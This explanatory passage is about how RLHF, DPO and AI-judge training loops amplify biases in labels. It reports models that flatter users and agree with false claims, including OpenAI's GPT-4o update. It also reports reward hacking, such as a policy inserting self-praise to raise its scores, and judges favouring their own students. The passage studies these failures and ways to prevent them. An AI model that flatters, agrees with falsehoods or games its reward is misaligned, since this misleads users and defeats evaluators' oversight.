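Agreement can win most comparisons even when *B* is negative. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is grossly false, wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but *B* is slightly negative (−0.02) because the tenth response's heavy losses outweigh the small advantage of the other nine.

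When the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a positive *B* guarantees a reward gap only if it exceeds ε/(δ(1−δ)), where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities on these pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. With δ at 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, which is too high for the theorem to guarantee a gap in the running example.

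Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. Agreement can feel more supportive, or labellers may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, people who label responses to their own prompts should produce more biased data than independent labellers, but nobody has tested this yet.

One experiment measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each question, it compared 64 responses generated under an instruction to support the user with 64 generated under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

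They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N made the selected response more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. A Llama 3 model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the SFT model it started from.

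The best-of-N result supports the theory well, but the 30% to 40% figure is less certain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the tone or length of the responses as well as their accuracy. Some prompts also had no false claim to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### How much human labels favour agreement

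*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described each pair of responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and used logistic regression to predict the human labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Labellers also tended to prefer truthful responses, so the two preferences conflicted whenever a user was wrong.

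*From Preference Data to Personalization* distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. The researchers had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which records choices by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable response, leaving out ties |
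|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These leanings are about as large as those in the worked example, but much of the agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, labellers chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points in hh-rlhf and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, while labellers in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Whether labellers reward flattery therefore depends heavily on who they are and what the project asks of them.

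A reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, even from labels that favour agreement only when the user is right. If most users in a dataset are right, rewarding all agreement predicts the labels well, and a small reward model that cannot tell true claims from false ones has little other information to use. The researchers raise this possibility but did not train models on the human labels to test it.

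In their training runs with an AI judge, described earlier, the effect of a bias in the judge's instructions grew as training went on. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had a language model write one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

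| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with the emphasising rubrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By the end of training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, given that the values were picked to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But the gap was still growing when training stopped. The algorithm also divides the scores in each group of responses by their spread. If the scores in a group differ only because of agreement, a difference of 0.1 points therefore trains the policy about as strongly as a difference of 3 points.

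### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Reward models pick up other biases in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs of responses.

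The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choice differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. This rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and lowest for structure, at about 15% for the reward models, because people liked the structured versions too. For sycophancy, people and the reward models both chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, while the AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

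All four reward models had trained on the same dataset, Skywork, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source there. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list structure, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

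A preference of 65.5% in the labels and 89.5% in the models does not by itself prove that the reward models exaggerated the bias. A reward model that fits a 65.5% preference perfectly will score the structured version 0.64 higher in every pair that is otherwise equal, and a count of wins does not show the size of that lead. The negative correlation with people's choices is better evidence of a fault, because it means the models rewarded features that people, on balance, slightly disliked when nothing else changed.

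### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

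The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 0.2 higher than correction. The sum favours correction by 0.1. With beta at 0.05, training would lower a policy's rate of agreement from 30% to about 5%. If a developer halves the weight of the main reward, the sum favours agreement by 0.05, and the rate instead rises from 30% to 54%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

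The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval, and such checks can miss a fault caused by training on that approval. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

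### When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of labellers, which avoided constantly paying people for new judgements. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices, optimised against the proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores.

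For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The gain peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at exp(*a*/*b*), which is 2.7 times as far. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that goes 7.4 times past the peak has lost everything it gained. Best-of-N selection followed a curve of a different form, also with a decline.

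The proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided responses from PPO training into those in which every token was supported by the proxy's training data and those with at least one token that was not. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons in the first group but only 58.1% in the second, and responses of the second kind became more common as training continued.

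Over-optimisation and the growth of a label bias are easy to confuse, because both can leave a policy with a high reward and poor answers. Over-optimisation comes from the reward model's errors in predicting labellers' preferences. In the 55-in-100 example, the reward model predicts those preferences without error, and the policy still ends up agreeing with false claims. An experiment with a gold model cannot detect this harm, because it uses the gold model's scores as the measure of quality.

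### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta. SLiC is a direct method that stops updating on a pair once its margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

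As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a small beta, most did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same setting and declined less, as its finite target would suggest.

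In reinforcement learning, the warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while independent evaluations get worse. In DPO, the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate at a given model size. A falling probability for the preferred responses was not a reliable warning sign either, because win rates at first improved as that probability fell.

A newer result links the safe distance to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

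$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond about log *M*, extra distance brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40%, if constant factors are ignored.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% when random disagreement changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, growth with log *M* itself fitted the data almost equally well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

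Their advice to allow more distance as the dataset grows is sound when errors are random but risky when labellers share a bias, because a looser penalty enlarges that bias. In the running example, a developer who buys many more labels and therefore lowers beta from 0.1 to 0.05 raises agreement with false claims from 76% to 96%.

### A larger beta, early stopping and ensembles

A larger beta limits the influence of good and bad labels alike, as it does with random errors. With beta at 1, the policy in the example agrees with false claims only 34% of the time, but the frequency of a useful habit that people prefer 60 times in 100 would also rise only from 30% to 39%.

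In the two-stage method, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It mostly made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of reward against distance. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with PPO and similarly found that the penalty kept true reward rising only near the starting point.

In direct training, a larger beta also lowered the KL divergence, but it did not make the policy rely less on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward. The prediction was better in small models and when a large beta kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the labels first.

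Early stopping works for both methods if the developer has a trustworthy outside measure of quality. Stopping at a fixed level of the learned reward is less reliable. Dai and colleagues tested a version of PPO that held the proxy score near a chosen limit, but the gold score kept changing. Stopping early helps with a shared bias for the same reason a larger beta does, and it has the same drawback.

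Ensembles replace one reward model with several and lower a response's score when the models disagree. Dai and colleagues combined four reward models, using either the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement, and the policies still over-optimised. All four models could overrate the same unfamiliar response. An ensemble is even less useful against a bias in the labels, because every model in it learns that bias from the same data. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to replace with an ensemble.

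Their own method gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data would not support. With this method, the gold score kept rising throughout training for all three sizes of proxy. But the method relies on the reward model being right about familiar responses, so it would not penalise flattery that labellers had seen and liked.

### Controlling length

Length is the easiest bias to correct because anyone can measure it. But in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding a length correction to the DPO loss did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The corrected model did better once they adjusted for length, but worse than ordinary DPO when both stayed close to the reference policy. The policy clearly exploited other features besides length.

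In the two-stage method, a developer can change the reward model instead. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from a small number of factors that can only add to it, and push the weights of most factors towards zero. They tested the model on difficult pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs, even though length had not been specified as a bias to correct.

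Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from the original model and a policy trained by PPO with a larger version of this reward model. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original model 31% of the time. The test was small, and Duan and colleagues do not report whether the policy's responses got shorter. The approach should work best when other qualities explain the labels just as well as length does. If labellers choose longer answers because they are longer, a model that fits the labels has to learn that preference.

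### Penalising agreement and balancing the data

A developer who knows which behaviour the labels overrate can subtract it from the reward. Among all policies that agree with a false claim no more often than the reference policy does, Shapira and colleagues find the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution. It comes from taking a fixed amount off the reward of every agreeing response:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\,\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}\right\}$$

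In the running example, the penalty is 0.20, equal to agreement's lead in the labels, and the policy goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. The rate falls no lower, so the starting model's faults remain.

The same idea works in the DPO loss. Let *A* be 1 for a response that agrees with a false claim and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \lambda\,\big[A(y_w) - A(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

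The added term accounts for the labellers' leaning, so training does not build that leaning into the policy. With λ at 0.20, a margin of zero fits the 55–45 split, so the policy stays at 30%.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a language model, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The difficult part is detecting agreement with a false claim, because someone has to know that the claim is false. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out facts that count against the user's claim.

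Balancing the data acts on the labels, so in principle it suits both methods. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given fault, rewrote the rejected response to add the fault, and trained reward models further on the new pairs. The share of test pairs on which the reward models conflicted with the human majority changed as follows.

| Feature | Change in conflict with people, in points |
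|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for sycophancy and structure got worse because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did, and the new pairs made the models favour them too little. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so the effect on a policy trained by PPO or DPO is still unknown.

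Training also enlarges an overcorrection. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs about false claims, and the agreeing response wins 550 of them. Adding 100 pairs in which the correction wins makes the score 550 to 550. Adding another 100 gives corrections a reward lead of 0.17, and with beta at 0.1 the policy then agrees only 7% of the time. This is welcome when the user is wrong, but if the reward model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, the policy will also start contradicting users who are right. The added pairs therefore need to include true claims for which the agreeing response wins.

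## AI judges used over repeated rounds of training

Developers often repeat the cycle of generating responses, judging them and training on the labels. Whether a judge's bias grows from round to round depends mainly on whether the judge changes and whether the KL penalty still ties the policy to the original model.

### A small bias over five rounds

The earlier example of false claims can be repeated with a much weaker bias. The original policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and the judge prefers agreement to correction 51 times in 100, which gives agreement a reward lead of 0.04. The calculation assumes that nothing else affects the reward, that beta is 0.1 and that every round reaches the ideal policy. One round of training with this judge multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.04/0.1), or 1.49, so the policy then agrees 39% of the time.

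A fixed judge has the same lead in every round. If the original model remains the reference policy, the ideal policy never changes and agreement stays at 39%. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the odds rise by the same factor every time. After *k* rounds with a lead of *a*, they are

$$o_k = o_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,a}{\beta}\right)$$

Five rounds with beta at 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round with beta at 0.02.

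If the judge is a copy of the latest policy, its lead can change too. Suppose the lead grows by *c* for each unit that training has added to the policy's log-odds of agreeing:

$$a_{k+1} = a_1 + c\,\ln\frac{o_k}{o_0}$$

The table shows how often the policy agrees with false claims when *c* is 0.05, a value invented for illustration.

| Round | Fixed judge, original reference | Fixed judge, new reference each round | Updated judge, original reference | Updated judge, new reference each round |
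|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| 3 | 39% | 59% | 46% | 74% |
| 4 | 39% | 68% | 48% | 92% |
| 5 | 39% | 76% | 48% | 99% |

The bias keeps compounding only in the last column, where the judge's lead grows by half each round, from 0.04 to 0.20. With the original reference, an updated judge's bias levels off at 49% because *c* is smaller than beta. It would not level off if beta were below 0.05. If training makes the model a better judge, *c* can be negative, and the bias then shrinks.

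In real training loops, other factors slow the growth of sycophancy. A judge may favour a little flattery but penalise a lot. The labels also become less informative as the policy agrees more often. If it agrees with the user 95% of the time, fewer than one in ten pairs contain both an agreeing response and a correction.

### Self-rewarding training

In the best-known loop with an updated judge, the policy labels its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to score a response, keeping only examples whose scores matched human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

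1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scored responses, leaving out ties.

The new model then wrote and judged the responses for the next round. Yuan and colleagues count three rounds, with the fine-tuning as the first.

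| | Round 1 (SFT) | Round 2 (DPO) | Round 3 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length, compared with round 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| Agreement with human rankings of responses | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The win rates come from GPT-4 and are not corrected for length, so the extra length may account for part of the gain. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, blind, and found a larger advantage over the SFT model in later rounds. The judging test used human-written responses, so it does not show how well the model judged its own increasingly long ones.

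*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the loop by having the model also compare its own judgements and train on the better ones. To control length, the training pairs used the shortest of the high-scoring responses as the preferred answer and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the rejected answer. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its responses hardly grew longer.

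The judge's biases nevertheless grew. When the model compared two of its own judgements with different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time before the first round of training and 98% afterwards. It also became more biased towards the judgement shown first. After two rounds, its average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good responses from very good ones. The researchers trained the model's judging in only the first two rounds. Repeated training can evidently improve a policy, at least as measured by GPT-4, while making its judge worse in some respects.

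### Loops that got worse

A model can also reward itself without a judging prompt. The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the current policy's log-probability for a response as the reward, and the same policy as the reference. With beta at 1, an ideal update squares the odds of one response against another. If one of two responses starts with a 60% share, its share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but entrenches its mistakes if not.

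In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested a related loop in which a model ranked its own responses by their implicit reward. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, so no judge could inflate the results. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 80.2% after SFT to 81.0% after one round of DPO, then fell to 68.6% by the fifth round. Llama 2's fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds.

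Much of this decline may have come from training on nearly arbitrary choices as if they were certain. A judge with a stable bias would rank the same responses in much the same order from one round to the next. In the Llama 3 loop, successive models' rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.22 and then −0.08, so they agreed slightly less often than unrelated rankings would. The decline therefore probably didn't come from one steadily growing bias.

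*CREAM* compares the current model's ranking of responses with the previous model's and uses their agreement to soften the preference labels. If the two models order 70% of pairs the same way, the preferred response gets a label of 0.7 instead of 1. With this change, Llama 3's accuracy reached 83.7% and was still 82.7% after the fifth round of DPO. The method cannot detect a bias that both models share.

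Quality can fall even when the judge stays the same. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a fixed preference model for five passes of training. Without a control that responds to signs of drift, the length-adjusted win rate fell between the second and fifth passes, by 9.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter preference model and by 8.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), Llama 3's score rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9% in a loop with a prompted judge. The researchers suspect that reusing prompts in every round contributed to the fall.

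A judge's task also becomes harder as the policy improves. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a coaching model in conversations with a simulated client, using an AI judge's labels. A trained practitioner, who did not know which round each pair of responses came from, agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs from rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12. Agreement dropped as the two responses became more alike. Retraining the simulated client slowed this by giving the coach new situations in which it still made clear mistakes.

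### Whether compounding is inevitable

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait must grow when models train on their predecessors' outputs. They gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then ran repeated training cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100.

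With supervised training, traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In 270 runs on documents that the previous model had written, a trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12. Growth in the chat experiments was also hard to reproduce. When one run for superstitious optimism was repeated with ten new random seeds, the trait never grew again, while for sycophancy it grew in five of ten repeats.

DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model, and in the one configuration where it remained, it stopped after the second cycle.

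The difference matches the calculation above because Roe and colleagues used each cycle's starting model as the reference policy. Imitation only aims to copy the previous model, whereas DPO pushes the policy further from the original in each cycle. However, the experiment had no judge. The newest model's response was always treated as the preferred one, a far stronger and steadier bias than a 51–49 preference.

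As the trait grew, the range of likely continuations widened at first, but it narrowed in runs where the text became incoherent. Under DPO, coherence scores usually stayed fairly high while sentences became much shorter, so a developer who checked only coherence could miss the change.

A similar process has occurred outside the laboratory, in OpenAI's models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the models' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, that reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

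The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Mentions rose again with that model, although it never launched with the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. This shows how a rewarded habit can pass into later models when outputs are reused as training data. In its account, OpenAI does not identify an AI judge as the source of the reward.

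### Preference leakage

A judge's preferences can also reach a model through training data and then raise that model's score when the same judge evaluates it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 tests.

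Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

where

$$\mathrm{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)+\mathrm{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means the two judges agree about the students.

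| Pair of models | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% from the related judge and 38% from the other, if the students are otherwise equal. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could still be biased judges despite their near-zero scores, since they may share a bias.

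Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that supplied the training data, using Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between judge and data source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data source is a student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
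| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the closest to a test over generations of models, because the judge's answers trained one student, whose answers trained the next. The bias persisted almost unchanged through the extra step and did not grow.

The score was 23.6% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. But SFT students trained on the large model's text, while DPO students first trained on human-written data and then learned only from the large model's choices between pairs of responses. The gap may therefore reflect how much of the large model's style was in the data, rather than any protection from the DPO loss. The DPO result also comes from a single round, so it is weak evidence about what happens over many rounds.

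The judges could not reliably recognise their students' responses, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the responses carried traces of their source. In a later test, rewriting responses to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no clear safe threshold.

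### How a related judge hides a bias

Suppose that training with an AI judge makes a model use headings and bullet points in every answer and changes nothing else. If the judge prefers the formatted answers 60% of the time and people prefer them 45% of the time, the new model's win rate over the old one is 60% when measured by the judge but 45% when measured by people. The judge's bias caused the change and also makes it score as an improvement. If this happens in each round of repeated training, every round can look like progress even when people like the answers less.

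Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 for bias towards its student models, such as Vicuna, by comparing its choices with human labels on pairs in which one response came from a student. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student when people preferred the other response was 17.8 points higher than the rate of the opposite mistake. Calibrating the judge with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Asking it to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points, and paraphrasing the responses did not help.

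Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, a leaderboard judged by GPT-4, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to separate the effect of leakage from other differences between the leaderboards.

### What has and hasn't been measured

Researchers have measured several harms in repeated rounds of training with AI judges: longer responses, inflated scores, stronger position bias, lower accuracy on questions with known answers, and the growth of a deliberately planted trait. Preference leakage is well measured after one generation of training, but it has been measured after two generations in only one setting.

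It is still an extrapolation to say that a judge's slight bias towards flattery or a political view would grow with each round of training in a large commercial model. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate for such growth under continual DPO, but their DPO experiments tested other traits. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) points out that most research on AI judges measures their reliability in a single round, which does not show what happens when a system keeps adapting to them.

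### Safeguards for repeated loops

The simplest safeguard is to restart from the original model each round and use that model as the reference policy, which requires little beyond extra training. Restarting was also the safer choice in the RLHF experiment by Wolf and colleagues described earlier, but it limits how far the policy can improve. It also doesn't remove bias from the labels, so the policy still acquires the bias from one round of training.

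If the judge is a separate model, training the policy does not also change the judge. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-rewarding with an external reward model, helped by the correct answers to the test tasks' training questions, Llama 2 reached 59.4% instead of falling to 40.1%. But an independent judge does not always give better results. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, using a 34-billion-parameter external reward model led to a lower first-round win rate than using the model's own judgements (24.6% against 27.9%), perhaps because of the reward model's length bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) recommends combining several judges, which has the limits described earlier for panels.

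Tasks with checkable answers leave less to the judge's discretion. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy learned to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, but it raised its scores by inserting phrases that praised its own predictions. The developers then required an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, so self-praise earned nothing in those cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes similar checks for systems that rewrite prompts instead of training a model, after some prompts had begun to mimic the judge's phrasing.

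Anchoring the judge means having it score the same stored responses every round. Since the responses don't change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. This check reveals drift such as the rise from 4.1 to 4.7 in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* cites a method of this kind that correctly attributed drift to the judge or the system in all 240 test cases. If the stored responses don't include the kinds of fault that the policy might develop, the check will miss them.

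Fresh human labels can correct a bias that the judge and policy share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias grew quickly in the early rounds of repeated RLHF but had largely stopped growing by the fifth, because the preference data had become less biased. The policy's win rate also improved more slowly in that round.

People can check the judge by relabelling a sample of its choices, but a small sample cannot detect a small bias. Distinguishing a 51–49 preference from an even split takes about 10,000 pairs. The bias's effect on the policy is much easier to detect. In the example at the start of this section, agreement with false claims rises from 30% to 39% in one round, and checking about 500 responses before and after training would be enough to detect the increase.
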